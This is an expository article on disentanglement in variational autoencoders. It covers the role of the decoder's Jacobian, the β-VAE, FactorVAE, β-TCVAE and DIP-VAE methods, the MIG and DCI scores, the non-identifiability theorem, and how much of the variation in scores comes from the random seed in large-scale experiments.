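# Disentanglement in variational autoencoders: what it requires of the decoder's Jacobian and why results vary across runs

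## Variational autoencoders, factors and the decoder's Jacobian

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network model that learns, from examples alone, to compress an observation such as an image into a short list of numbers and to generate new observations from such lists. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced VAEs as a way to fit probability models with hidden variables to large data sets. Researchers later noticed that in some trained VAEs each number controls one recognisable property of the image, such as an object's horizontal position or its size. They call such a model disentangled. The training objective contains no term for this, and since 2017 researchers have tried to explain it through theory and experiment. Much of their explanation relies on the Jacobian matrix of the decoder, the network that turns the numbers into an image.

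### The model and its objective

The decoder is a network d that takes a code z = (z₁, …, zₙ), whose coordinates zᵢ are called latents, and outputs an image d(z). To generate an image x, the model first draws z from the prior, a standard Gaussian in which the latents are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws x from a Gaussian centred on d(z), with the same noise variance σ² at every pixel.

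The encoder works in the other direction, from images to codes. Many codes could have produced a given image, some more probably than others, and the distribution over them is the posterior. Computing it exactly requires an integral over the whole latent space, which has no closed form when the decoder is a neural network. The encoder is a second network that outputs a Gaussian approximation q(z|x), with a mean μᵢ(x) and a variance τᵢ²(x) for each latent and no covariances between latents. This approximation is called the diagonal posterior, and a full posterior is a Gaussian that also allows covariances. Kingma and Welling chose the diagonal form for simplicity and noted in a footnote that their method did not depend on it. That choice later became the leading candidate explanation for disentanglement.

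Training should make the observed images probable, that is, raise log p(x). This quantity contains the same intractable integral, so a VAE maximises a lower bound on it, the ELBO (evidence lower bound). *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) derives the bound in a form that shows exactly what it leaves out:

log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another; it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. The ELBO therefore falls short of the log-likelihood by precisely the encoder's error in approximating the posterior. For the Gaussian decoder, and with a weight β on the divergence from the prior, the objective is

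ELBO_β(x) = −(1/2σ²) · E‖x − d(z)‖² − (β/2) · Σᵢ ( μᵢ² + τᵢ² − log τᵢ² − 1 ) + constant

where the expectation E runs over codes z drawn from q(z|x), and the constant depends only on σ² and the number of pixels. The left-hand term is the reconstruction term: encode the image, draw a code, decode it, and measure the squared error. The sum is the divergence KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) written out. It is a charge for information. A latent whose posterior simply equals the prior, with μᵢ = 0 and τᵢ = 1 for every image, costs nothing and transmits nothing. A latent that reports the value 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 costs about 2.3 nats (units of information in natural logarithms), and most of that is the price of the small variance.

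In each training step, the encoder outputs the means μᵢ and variances τᵢ², and the program draws noise ε from a standard Gaussian to form zᵢ = μᵢ + τᵢεᵢ. The decoder produces an image from z, and gradient ascent on the objective updates both networks together. Writing zᵢ this way lets the gradient pass through μᵢ and τᵢ to the encoder. It also means that during training the decoder receives μ only with added noise, whose scale the encoder sets.

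Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE, and models with β above 1 are called β-VAEs. When σ² is fixed, β and σ² matter only through their product, because dividing the objective by β leaves an ordinary ELBO with noise variance βσ². *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2026) extends this equivalence beyond Gaussian decoders. Raising β therefore means assuming noisier images, which explains why β-VAEs tend to produce blurry reconstructions.

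### Factors, and two scores for finding them

Testing whether a latent has found a property of the data requires data with known properties. The standard example is dSprites. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) describes it as one of the two most common data sets in this field. Each image shows one white shape on a black background and is completely determined by five factors: shape (3 kinds), size (6 values), rotation (40), horizontal position (32) and vertical position (32). Every combination occurs once, which makes 737,280 images. The VAE receives the images without their factor values.

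A latent matches a factor when changing that latent alone changes that factor and nothing else. Disentanglement therefore depends on which coordinates the model uses, as well as on what information the code contains. Suppose a trained model has one latent for a shape's horizontal position and another for its vertical position. If we replace them with their sum and difference, the new pair contains the same information, and a suitably adjusted decoder reconstructs every image as well as before. But each new latent moves the shape along a diagonal, so neither matches a factor.

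Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed a score built to detect this, the mutual information gap (MIG). The mutual information I(zⱼ; wₖ) is the amount by which knowing latent zⱼ reduces uncertainty about factor wₖ, and the entropy H(wₖ) is the uncertainty there was to begin with. For K factors,

MIG = (1/K) · Σₖ [ I(z₍ₖ₎; wₖ) − I(z₍ₖ₎′; wₖ) ] / H(wₖ)

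where z₍ₖ₎ is the latent with the most information about factor wₖ and z₍ₖ₎′ is the runner-up. The score lies between 0 and 1. In the diagonal example the sum and the difference are equally informative about horizontal position, so the gap for that factor is 0, and likewise for vertical position. If the other three factors each had a perfect latent of their own, the model would score 0.6.

MIG values from different papers are not always comparable. Chen and colleagues computed the score from sampled codes over the whole data set and excluded shape as a nuisance factor. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses the encoder's means for 10,000 images, sorted into 20 bins per latent. MIG also compares latents separately for each factor, so the same latent could in principle have the highest mutual information with two factors without penalty.

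*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) introduces DCI, which covers that side. The evaluator trains a regressor to predict each true factor from the latents and records how much each latent contributed to each prediction. This gives three scores. Disentanglement is high when each latent matters for a single factor, completeness is high when each factor depends on a single latent, and informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are. Researchers who quote a single DCI figure usually mean disentanglement, which is an average over latents that gives little weight to unused ones. In the diagonal example, if the other three latents are perfect and the two mixed ones are equally important for both positions, disentanglement is about 0.83, so the same model scores much higher on DCI than on MIG. Disentanglement can be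 0 even when the predictions are perfect. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a code that mixes all factors linearly in equal measure, from which a linear regressor recovers every factor perfectly.

The disentanglement score also depends on the choice of regressor. Eastwood and Williams tested codes from four methods on rendered images of a teapot with varying pose and colour. With random forests as regressors, disentanglement was 0.50 for principal component analysis (PCA, a classical linear method), 0.86 for an ordinary VAE, 0.90 for a β-VAE with β = 6 and 0.91 for InfoGAN, a generative adversarial network rather than an autoencoder. With linear regressors, the scores were 0.29, 0.67, 0.66 and 0.75 in the same order, and the β-VAE no longer scored slightly higher than the ordinary VAE.

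A perfect score may be impossible for reasons unrelated to training. Angles form a circle, but a single latent with a Gaussian prior takes values on a line, so it cannot follow a full turn without a jump. Eastwood and Williams found several latents that resembled the sine and cosine of the teapot's angle. Rotation in dSprites has the same difficulty, and a square also looks the same after a quarter turn, so its image does not determine its rotation.

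Both scores need the true factors, because every term of MIG contains wₖ and DCI trains its regressors on the true values. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) reports no disentanglement score for the handwritten digits of MNIST, because the digit's label cannot substitute for the unknown factors behind the handwriting. Anyone can inspect the decoder without knowing the factors.

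### The decoder's Jacobian

Take a decoder small enough to write down, with two latents and three pixels:

```
pixel 1 = 4·z₁ + 2·z₂              | 4   2 |
pixel 2 = 4·z₁ − 1·z₂          J = | 4  −1 |
pixel 3 = 2·z₁ − 2·z₂              | 2  −2 |
```

The matrix J on the right is the decoder Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each pixel with respect to each latent. Column i is itself a small image: the change in the output when latent i moves by one unit. Here the columns are (4, 4, 2), with length 6, and (2, −1, −2), with length 3. Their dot product is 8 − 4 − 4 = 0, so they are at right angles. The matrix JᵀJ collects these facts, with squared lengths on the diagonal and dot products off it:

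```
JᵀJ = | 36  0 |
      |  0  9 |
```

The columns of J are orthogonal exactly when JᵀJ is diagonal. A small step ε in the code changes the output by about Jε, whose squared length is ‖Jε‖² = εᵀJᵀJε. If JᵀJ is diagonal with entries 36 and 9, this equals 36ε₁² + 9ε₂². There is no cross term, so the squared effects of the two latents add.

Now turn the latent axes by 45 degrees, as in the diagonal example, and adjust the decoder to match. The new columns are (6, 3, 0)/√2 and (−2, −5, −4)/√2, and

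```
J′ᵀJ′ = |  22.5  −13.5 |
        | −13.5   22.5 |
```

After the rotation, the Jacobian's columns have equal lengths and are no longer at right angles. The rotated decoder still generates the same images with the same probabilities, because a standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation.

The singular value decomposition separates what the rotation changed from what it left unchanged. It factors any Jacobian as J = USVᵀ. Vᵀ first rotates latent space (possibly with a reflection), S then stretches each axis by a factor sᵢ called a singular value, and U places the result in image space. Equivalently, a unit step along the right singular vector vᵢ, the i-th column of V, changes the image by sᵢ in the direction uᵢ, the i-th column of U. J maps a unit circle of codes to an ellipse in image space, and the vᵢ are the latent directions it maps to the ellipse's axes.

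Both decoders above have singular values 6 and 3 and the same U, but they differ in V. In the original, v₁ and v₂ are the latent axes, which is what makes the Jacobian axis-aligned (the order and signs of the vectors do not matter). In the rotated version, v₁ is (1, −1)/√2, so a step of a given size changes the image most when it raises the first latent and lowers the second by the same amount.

In this example orthogonal columns and axis alignment came and went together. Rolínek and colleagues prove that they always do, provided the singular values are non-zero and all different. The proof is short. Substituting the decomposition gives

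JᵀJ = V S² Vᵀ

so the columns of V are eigenvectors of JᵀJ, with the squared singular values as eigenvalues. If V merely permutes the axes and flips signs, then VS²Vᵀ is S² with its diagonal entries reordered, which is diagonal, and the columns of J are orthogonal. Conversely, suppose JᵀJ is diagonal. Its diagonal entries are the squared singular values, all different by assumption, and the only eigenvectors of a diagonal matrix with distinct entries lie along the coordinate axes. Each column of V is therefore a latent axis, up to sign.

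The condition on the singular values matters in practice. If both equal 3, then JᵀJ is 9 times the identity matrix under every rotation of the latents, so the columns are always orthogonal and orthogonality doesn't determine a particular set of axes. Rolínek and colleagues deliberately produced this case with a linear β-VAE and data from a flat square embedded in three dimensions. When the two sides of the square had the same scale, repeated runs settled at arbitrary angles, and a disentanglement score modelled on MIG was 0.51 ± 0.28. Stretching one side by a factor of 1.2 raised the score to 0.76 ± 0.25, and a factor of 1.5 raised it to 0.98 ± 0.06.

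A decoder for dSprites is nonlinear, so J changes from one code to the next, and everything above applies at each code separately. For an upright square, the column for horizontal position is positive along the leading edge and negative along the trailing edge, and the column for vertical position follows the same pattern along the top and bottom. The two columns are nonzero on different pixels except at the corners, where their products cancel, so they are orthogonal. The column for size is positive along all four edges and is orthogonal to both. But if the two position latents move the square at the same rate, their columns also have the same length, and the columns for the two diagonal movements are then orthogonal too. At that point in latent space, requiring orthogonal columns doesn't distinguish the two position factors from their sum and difference.

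Axis alignment is a property of the decoder and is defined without reference to factors. Disentanglement also requires that the directions in which the decoder stretches latent space correspond to the factors used to generate the data, such as size and position. We still have to explain why the latents should line up with the factors at all, given that a rotated decoder assigns every image the same probability as the original, and why they do so only in some runs. Across restarts of the same β-VAE on dSprites that differed only in their random numbers, Rolínek and colleagues' score was 0.33 ± 0.15.

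## Independent latents as the goal, and why independence is not enough (2017–2018)

The earliest explanation for disentanglement was statistical. dSprites contains every combination of its factors exactly once, so the factors are independent, meaning that knowing a shape's size gives no information about its position. If training makes the latents independent too, each might come to represent one factor. In 2017 and 2018 researchers built several models on this idea, and disentanglement scores rose. But latents that mix all the factors can be as independent as latents that separate them, so independence can't be the whole explanation.

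### β-VAE and limited capacity

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, sought the best reconstructions while keeping the divergence KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) below a fixed limit. This constraint can be replaced by subtracting the divergence from the objective, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier β. A tighter limit corresponds to a larger β. Higgins and colleagues expected that setting β above 1 would reduce the information the encoder can transmit, so that it needs an efficient code, and would move its posteriors closer to a prior whose latents are independent. They hypothesised that if the data have independent factors, the resulting code will give each factor its own latent.

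In an ordinary VAE trained on photographs of celebrities, the latent that turned the head also changed the person's expression, glasses and apparent gender. With β = 250, Higgins and colleagues found a latent that turned only the head. They used β = 5 for images of chairs and β = 20 for rendered faces. They had no way to compute a good value beforehand, so someone has to choose it using labelled factors or by looking at the images.

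They proposed a score to provide numerical evidence. The evaluator generates pairs of images that share the value of one factor, encodes them, averages the absolute differences between the codes, and trains a linear classifier to predict which factor is shared. The latent for that factor should differ least. As Chen and colleagues pointed out, this score does not measure whether the latents line up with the factors. If we rotate two perfect latents by 20 degrees, the averaged differences still form distinct patterns, and the classifier still succeeds. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, also found a β-VAE that did not encode the rotation of dSprites shapes but scored 100%, because the classifier could identify the missing factor by elimination.

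Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, 2018) tried to explain why limiting the information in the latents should help. They treated each latent as a noisy channel. When the latents can carry little information, the posteriors of different images overlap, and the decoder sometimes reconstructs one image as another. These mistakes add least to the reconstruction error when images with neighbouring codes look alike, so a good code places similar images close together. To illustrate this, they trained models on pictures of a single blurred blob in varying positions. An ordinary VAE spread the blob's two coordinates over four latents, and small steps in the code sometimes made the blob jump. A β-VAE with β = 150 used two latents, and small steps moved the blob smoothly.

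Burgess and colleagues acknowledged that a smooth code remains smooth after a rotation, so smoothness alone does not explain why the latents line up with the factors. They argued that the alignment arises because some factors matter more than others for reconstruction. Misplacing a shape by a few pixels lowers the likelihood more than an error in its orientation does, so an efficient encoder should transmit position more precisely than orientation. A diagonal posterior has one variance for each latent, so it can assign different precisions to two factors only if they lie on different latents. This was a hypothesis in 2018, and Rolínek and colleagues derived it formally a year later.

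Burgess and colleagues tested only the part about unequal importance. They gave a decoder the true dSprites factors with learnable amounts of noise and raised the total information budget from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats the model transmitted only position, always splitting the information equally between the horizontal and vertical coordinates. It began to transmit size at around 6 nats. The reconstructions showed the correct shape at 15.4 nats and the correct rotation at 23.8.

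This is good evidence that some factors matter more than others for reconstruction, but the model received the factors as inputs, so the experiment couldn't show whether an encoder would find them. The equal division between the two positions also suggests that both coordinates should be encoded with the same precision, in which case the argument gives no reason to prefer a horizontal and a vertical latent to two diagonal ones. The same ambiguity arose in the decoder when two columns of its Jacobian had equal length.

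Burgess and colleagues also turned the growing budget into a training method, now known as AnnealedVAE. It replaces the weighted divergence with γ·|KL − C|, where a large γ (1,000 in their runs) keeps the divergence near a target C. They raised C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. After training on a coloured version of dSprites, varying one latent at a time changed position, size, shape, rotation or colour separately, and the reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals.

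### Splitting the divergence

Neither paper isolated the part of the objective that rewards independence. The divergence in the ELBO compares the posterior for one image with the prior, whereas independence is a property of the codes of all images together. To connect them we need the aggregated posterior, which is the distribution of codes over the whole data set. For N training images it is

q(z) = (1/N) · Σₙ q(z|xₙ)

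Now write the ratio inside the divergence as a product of ratios. Because the prior is a product of one-dimensional densities p(zⱼ),

log [ q(z|x) / p(z) ] = log [ q(z|x) / q(z) ] + log [ q(z) / Πⱼ q(zⱼ) ] + Σⱼ log [ q(zⱼ) / p(zⱼ) ]

On the right, q(z) and Πⱼ q(zⱼ) each appear once above and once below a fraction line, so they cancel. Averaging both sides over images and their sampled codes gives

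(1/N) · Σₙ KL( q(z|xₙ) ‖ p(z) ) = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ) ) + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

The mutual information I(x; z) measures how much information a code contains about its image. The middle term is the total correlation, which is zero exactly when the latents are independent across the data set. The remaining sum measures how far the distribution of each latent, taken alone, is from its prior. Chen and colleagues derived this three-term split, while Kim and Mnih used a coarser one with two terms, I(x; z) and KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ).

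As an example of this split, suppose two latents are jointly Gaussian over the data set, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and the encoder's variance is 0.1 for both latents on every image. The averaged divergence is then 2.30 nats. The total correlation accounts for −½·ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51 nats, the per-latent terms are zero, and the mutual information is the remaining 1.79. If we remove the correlation alone, the divergence is still 2.30 nats, but all of it is now information about the image. Correlated latents use part of the divergence to encode the same information twice, so even an ordinary VAE's objective somewhat favors independent latents.

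Raising β increases the penalty on all the terms together. Chen and colleagues claimed that β-VAE works because of the total correlation term, and Kim and Mnih argued that a heavier penalty on mutual information may be unnecessary and even harmful. The heavier penalty makes the code lose details of the image, which blurs reconstructions, and if it is severe enough, the code no longer contains the factors. The natural next step was to penalise dependence between the latents more heavily without raising the penalty on mutual information.

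### FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and DIP-VAE

Total correlation is hard to compute during training, because q(z) is a mixture with one component for every image in the data set. The methods differ mainly in how they get around this.

| Method | Penalty added to the ordinary ELBO | How training estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | (β − 1) × the whole divergence | exact formula for each image |
| FactorVAE | γ × total correlation | a second network, the discriminator |
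| β-TCVAE | (β − 1) × total correlation | a sum over the current batch |
| DIP-VAE-I | squared deviations of the means' covariance matrix from the identity | covariance within the batch |
| DIP-VAE-II | the same for the covariance matrix of sampled codes | covariance within the batch |

Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE trains a discriminator to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. Shuffling permutes each latent's values across the images in a batch, separately for each latent, which removes any dependence between latents but preserves the distribution of each. If D(z) is the discriminator's estimated probability that z is a real code, the average of log [ D(z) / (1 − D(z)) ] over real codes estimates the total correlation. In Kim and Mnih's experiments, this estimate was consistently too low, but the true total correlation still fell during training, and fell further with a larger γ.

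On dSprites, the best setting of FactorVAE (γ = 40) averaged a disentanglement score of about 0.82 over ten seeds, against 0.73 for the best β-VAE (β = 4), with similar reconstruction error. The score was Kim and Mnih's own replacement for the flawed classifier score. It measures how reliably a factor can be identified from the latent that varies least when that factor is held fixed.

Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE has the same objective as FactorVAE, with γ = β − 1, and needs no discriminator. It estimates log q(z) by summing q(z|xₙ) over the images in the current batch. The sum always includes the image that produced the code, and that image contributes far more to q(z) than a random one. For each β, Chen and colleagues then averaged total correlation and MIG over 40 random initialisations. The averages had a strong negative correlation for β-TCVAE and a weaker correlation for β-VAE.

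This was the best evidence at the time that independence leads to disentanglement. But the averaging removes the variation between runs that we need to explain. Chen and colleagues reported that half of their β-TCVAE runs could still score poorly.

The role of mutual information remained unclear. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty on it, performance did not change significantly. Kim and Mnih nevertheless advised keeping the ordinary penalty, because related work on autoencoders had found that limiting the information in the code was essential. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025), which splits total correlation further, still calls the role of mutual information in disentanglement controversial.

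Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, had chosen a simpler target with DIP-VAE (the letters stand for "disentangled inferred prior"). They wanted the aggregated posterior to match the prior and settled for matching its covariance matrix to the identity. That makes the latents uncorrelated, which is weaker than independent. The covariance has two sources:

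Cov[z] = E[ Σ(x) ] + Cov[ μ(x) ]

Σ(x) is the encoder's covariance matrix for image x. With a diagonal posterior, Σ(x) has no off-diagonal entries, so any correlation between latents comes from the means μ(x). DIP-VAE-I penalises the covariance of the means, and DIP-VAE-II penalises the total covariance of the latents, which is the covariance of the means plus the average of Σ(x) over images.

Kumar and colleagues compared the models on dSprites using another score, SAP. For each factor, SAP measures how much more accurately the best latent predicts the factor than the second-best latent does. MIG makes a similar comparison using mutual information.

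| Model | SAP | Reconstruction error per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 0.04 | 0.0017 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 0.08 | 0.0032 |
| β-VAE, β = 60 | 0.55 | 0.0113 |
| DIP-VAE-I, weight 10 | 0.19 | 0.0018 |
| DIP-VAE-II, weight 500 | 0.53 | 0.0079 |

DIP-VAE-II disentangled nearly as well as the strongly weighted β-VAE, with about 30% less reconstruction error. DIP-VAE-I reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary VAE but disentangled much less. Kumar and colleagues attribute the weaker disentanglement to DIP-VAE-I forcing the mean of every latent to vary, so that when the model has more latents than the data have factors, the surplus latents encode parts of a factor.

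Another experiment fits poorly with the idea that disentanglement comes from making the latents independent. Chen and colleagues trained β-TCVAE on rendered faces whose two pose angles were statistically dependent. A code with one latent for each angle inherits that dependence, so its total correlation is positive and the penalty discourages it. Some runs still separated the two angles, although fewer than with independent angles, so something other than the penalty must have helped.

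### Rotation preserves independence

Higgins and colleagues warned that independent latents need not match the factors, since principal component analysis also produces independent coordinates that generally do not. Kim and Mnih called low total correlation "necessary but not sufficient", and gave the example of a model in which all latents but one equal the prior, so that total correlation is zero but the latents transmit almost nothing. That failure is easy to notice because the reconstructions are bad. A rotated code is harder to notice, because it is just as independent as the original code and reconstructs images equally well.

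Recall the diagonal example of the previous section, in which each new latent mixed a shape's horizontal and vertical position. If z₁ and z₂ are the original position latents, with independent standard normal distributions, a rotation of 45 degrees gives

z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  z₂′ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The joint density of the original pair depends only on z₁² + z₂². The new pair satisfies z₁′² + z₂′² = z₁² + z₂², so it has the same joint density. That density is a product of two standard normals, so the new latents are also independent.

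The decoder has to undo the rotation before it draws the image:

d′(z₁′, z₂′) = d( (z₁′ − z₂′)/√2, (z₁′ + z₂′)/√2 )

Every image keeps its probability, although raising z₁′ by one unit now moves the shape by 0.71 units in each direction.

Suppose the aggregated posterior equals the prior, as the methods above are all designed to achieve, and the encoder rotates its posteriors along with the latents. None of the quantities these methods penalise changes. The mutual information is the same because rotation is reversible, the total correlation and the per-latent divergences stay at zero, and the covariance matrix stays equal to the identity. So even at its optimum, a penalty on dependence doesn't favour the disentangled model over the rotated one. If such penalties do improve disentanglement, they need help from something that a rotation changes. The obvious candidate is the encoder's diagonal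 covariance, which generally prevents it from rotating its posteriors as we assumed.

### Non-Gaussian latents do not solve the problem

The rotation argument seems to depend on the prior being Gaussian. If z₁ and z₂ are uniform, their joint distribution fills a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond. The rotated coordinates are dependent, because an extreme value of one forces the other towards the middle. Perhaps independence would be enough with a different prior.

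With a linear decoder, independence is enough to identify the latents up to order and scale, as long as at most one of them is Gaussian. This is a classical result from independent component analysis (ICA), the older field that studies how to recover independent sources from their mixtures. The guarantee disappears when the mixing is nonlinear. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that independent components always exist in that case, and that there are infinitely many different sets of them.

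A construction that goes back to Georges Darmois in the 1950s shows that independence is easy to obtain. Suppose a shape's horizontal position h and vertical position v are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and we observe only their sum s = h + v and their difference d = h − v. Let y₁ be the fraction of all shapes whose sum is at most s, which is uniform between 0 and 1. Let y₂ be the fraction of shapes with sum s whose difference is at most d. Since y₂ is uniform between 0 and 1 for every value of s, it is independent of y₁.

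For a shape at h = 0.2 and v = 0.6, the sum is 0.8, so y₁ = 0.8²/2 = 0.32 and y₂ = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The pair (y₁, y₂) determines the shape's position and has the same distribution as (h, v), but y₁ depends only on the sum of the factors, and y₂ also mixes the two. The same method works for any pair of observed continuous variables, and reversing their order usually gives another independent pair.

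Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this result for disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Their Theorem 1 applies to any vector z of two or more latents whose joint density is a product of one-dimensional densities. For any such z, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, yet every component of f(z) changes with every component of z at almost every point. The codes z and f(z) are then completely entangled with each other.

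The proof constructs f in four steps. The first uses each latent's cumulative distribution function to convert it to a uniform variable, the second converts each uniform variable to a standard normal one, the third rotates the normal variables, and the fourth reverses both conversions. Only the rotation mixes the latents. It leaves the distribution of the standard normal variables unchanged, so reversing the conversions restores the original prior. In the example of the shape at (0.2, 0.6), the latents are already uniform, so the first step does nothing.

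| Step | Original code | After raising h alone |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform latents (h, v) | (0.20, 0.60) | (0.30, 0.60) |
| Convert to standard normal | (−0.84, 0.25) | (−0.52, 0.25) |
| Rotate by 45 degrees | (−0.42, 0.77) | (−0.19, 0.55) |
| Convert back to uniform | (0.34, 0.78) | (0.42, 0.71) |

Moving the shape horizontally changes both of the new latents. The square of uniform codes maps onto itself, whereas a plain rotation would have turned it into a diamond. For more than two latents, the proof uses an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries (in general a reflection, which also preserves the standard normal). Varying a free parameter in that matrix gives the infinite family.

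### What the theorem excludes and what it leaves open

Suppose an algorithm learns from unlabelled images and returns a code that is perfectly disentangled with respect to the factors z. The same images could have come from the factors f(z), through a decoder that first applies the inverse of f. Since the two processes generate identical data, the algorithm returns the same code in both cases, and that code is entangled with respect to f(z).

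Theorem 1 therefore rules out any general guarantee of recovering independent factors from unlabelled samples when the decoder may be an arbitrary function. More images would not help, because both processes produce exactly the same distribution p(x). A better estimator of total correlation would not help either, because the total correlation is zero in both cases. Locatello and colleagues stated the theorem for independent factors and expected it to extend to dependent ones. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (Kumar and Poole, 2020) later extended it to correlated priors.

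The theorem does not rule out an algorithm that succeeds on every data set of practical interest. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that real data may have structure that a suitable model can exploit. They conclude that success requires assumptions about both the model and the data. The model needs a bias that selects one code from the infinite family, and that bias has to match the process that generated the data. They then trained more than 12,000 models to test how reliably existing methods succeed in practice.

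One way around the theorem is to restrict the decoder. The entangled alternative uses the decoder d composed with the inverse of f, and a model class can contain d without containing this composition. In the previous section's three-pixel example, the original Jacobian had orthogonal columns and the rotated one did not, so requiring orthogonal columns would exclude the rotated decoder.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove that independent factors are identifiable if the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are orthogonal everywhere, at most one factor is Gaussian, and the decoder meets further regularity conditions. The earlier results they cite covered narrower classes of decoders, such as conformal maps, which preserve angles. The condition on Gaussian factors is needed because two Gaussian latents whose columns have equal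 length everywhere would bring back the rotation ambiguity.

The theorem also compares models only by the distribution of images they generate, whereas the ELBO also depends on the encoder's approximation error, which can differ between two decoders with equal likelihood. Kumar and Poole point out that with a standard normal prior and a diagonal Gaussian posterior, the construction in Locatello and colleagues' proof changes the ELBO unless two or more of the posterior variances are equal. The ELBO can therefore differ between choices of latent axes that give the same likelihood. The axes that maximize it need not be those of the factors, since an objective could also be highest for one particular mixture of the factors.

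## Twelve thousand models and the effect of the random seed (2018–2020)

Theorem 1 rules out a general guarantee of disentanglement, but existing methods might still succeed on the data sets researchers use. In 2018 it was hard to tell how often they did, because Kim and Mnih had averaged over ten seeds and Chen and colleagues over 40, and each group had used a score of its own design. Locatello and colleagues trained the leading methods under the same conditions, 50 times for every setting, and scored each trained model in six ways.

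### The design

They reimplemented six methods: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II. For each method they tried six regularisation strengths, varying the weight on its penalty or, in AnnealedVAE, the final information target. For β-VAE the values were β = 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 16, where β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. They trained every setting with 50 seeds on each of seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 models. Training them all on one graphics processor of the time would have taken about two and a half years.

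Four of the data sets already existed: dSprites, Shapes3D (a coloured object in a simple room), Cars3D (rendered cars) and SmallNORB (toys photographed from different angles under different lighting). Locatello and colleagues made the other three by giving the dSprites shapes random colours, a noisy background, or a background cut from Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*.

All other settings were the same for every model, including the convolutional encoder and decoder architecture, ten latents, batches of 64 images and 300,000 training steps. The decoder was Bernoulli, which treats each pixel value as a probability instead of adding Gaussian noise. The researchers chose all settings in advance and did not add regularization strengths after seeing the results.

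Four of the six scores have come up already: MIG, DCI disentanglement, SAP, and the classifier accuracy that Higgins and colleagues proposed (here called the BetaVAE score). The fifth, the FactorVAE score, is Kim and Mnih's replacement for the BetaVAE score. The sixth, modularity, is high when each latent shares information with at most one factor. All the scores except modularity ranked the models similarly on dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* versions, but their rankings agreed only mildly on the other data sets.

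### Independent samples, correlated means

The six methods were supposed to make the latents independent, so Locatello and colleagues tested whether they did. For each model, they encoded 10,000 images, fitted a Gaussian to the codes and computed the Gaussian's total correlation. This equals −½ ln det R, where R is the correlation matrix of the latents. The estimate only detects correlation, so a low value does not prove independence.

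As regularisation became stronger, total correlation generally fell for codes sampled from the posterior but mostly rose for the encoder's means, steeply in β-VAE and β-TCVAE and less steeply in FactorVAE.

Both can happen at once because the noise of a diagonal posterior adds variance to the latents but no covariance. For example, if the means of two latents have variance 0.1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the noise has variance 0.9, the sampled latents have variance 1 and a correlation of only 0.08. Their total correlation is 0.003 nats, compared with 0.51 nats for the means. An encoder can therefore keep the penalty low by adding enough noise, even if its means are strongly correlated.

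The study computed all six scores from the means, so penalties on the samples may have acted on the wrong quantity. DIP-VAE-I tests this idea because it penalises the covariance of the means directly, and its means did stay nearly uncorrelated. Its disentanglement scores were still not consistently better than those of the other methods. Uncorrelated means can still be dependent, but the result gives little reason to think that penalising the means instead of the samples would have solved the problem.

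### How much the method, the strength and the seed explain

For each data set and score, the study produced 1,800 numbers, one per model. Locatello and colleagues used least-squares regression to find out how much of their variance the method accounts for. With categories as inputs, the regression predicts every model's score by the average of its group, and the share of variance it explains is

R² = 1 − (mean squared distance from the group average) / (mean squared distance from the overall average)

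Averaged over all data sets and scores, grouping the models by the six methods explains 37% of the variance (R²), and grouping them by the 36 combinations of method and strength explains 59%. Models in the same combination differ only in their seed, so the seed accounts for the remaining 41%.

These averages hide large differences between data sets. Averaging the published percentages over the six scores gives:

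| Data set | Method alone | Method and strength | Remainder (seed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 65% | 83% | 17% |
| *Scream* dSprites | 63% | 77% | 23% |
| Coloured dSprites | 33% | 64% | 36% |
| dSprites | 34% | 60% | 40% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 56% | 44% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Noisy dSprites | 19% | 32% | 68% |

The seed's share of the variance also depends on the score. On dSprites, the seed accounts for 23% of the variance in DCI disentanglement but 44% in SAP.

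Locatello and colleagues concluded that the seed and the strength seem to matter more than the method. Together they do, accounting for 63%, but the strength by itself adds only 22 percentage points, fewer than the method. A value of the strength also has meaning only within a method, since β = 10 in a β-VAE and γ = 10 in FactorVAE weight different quantities.

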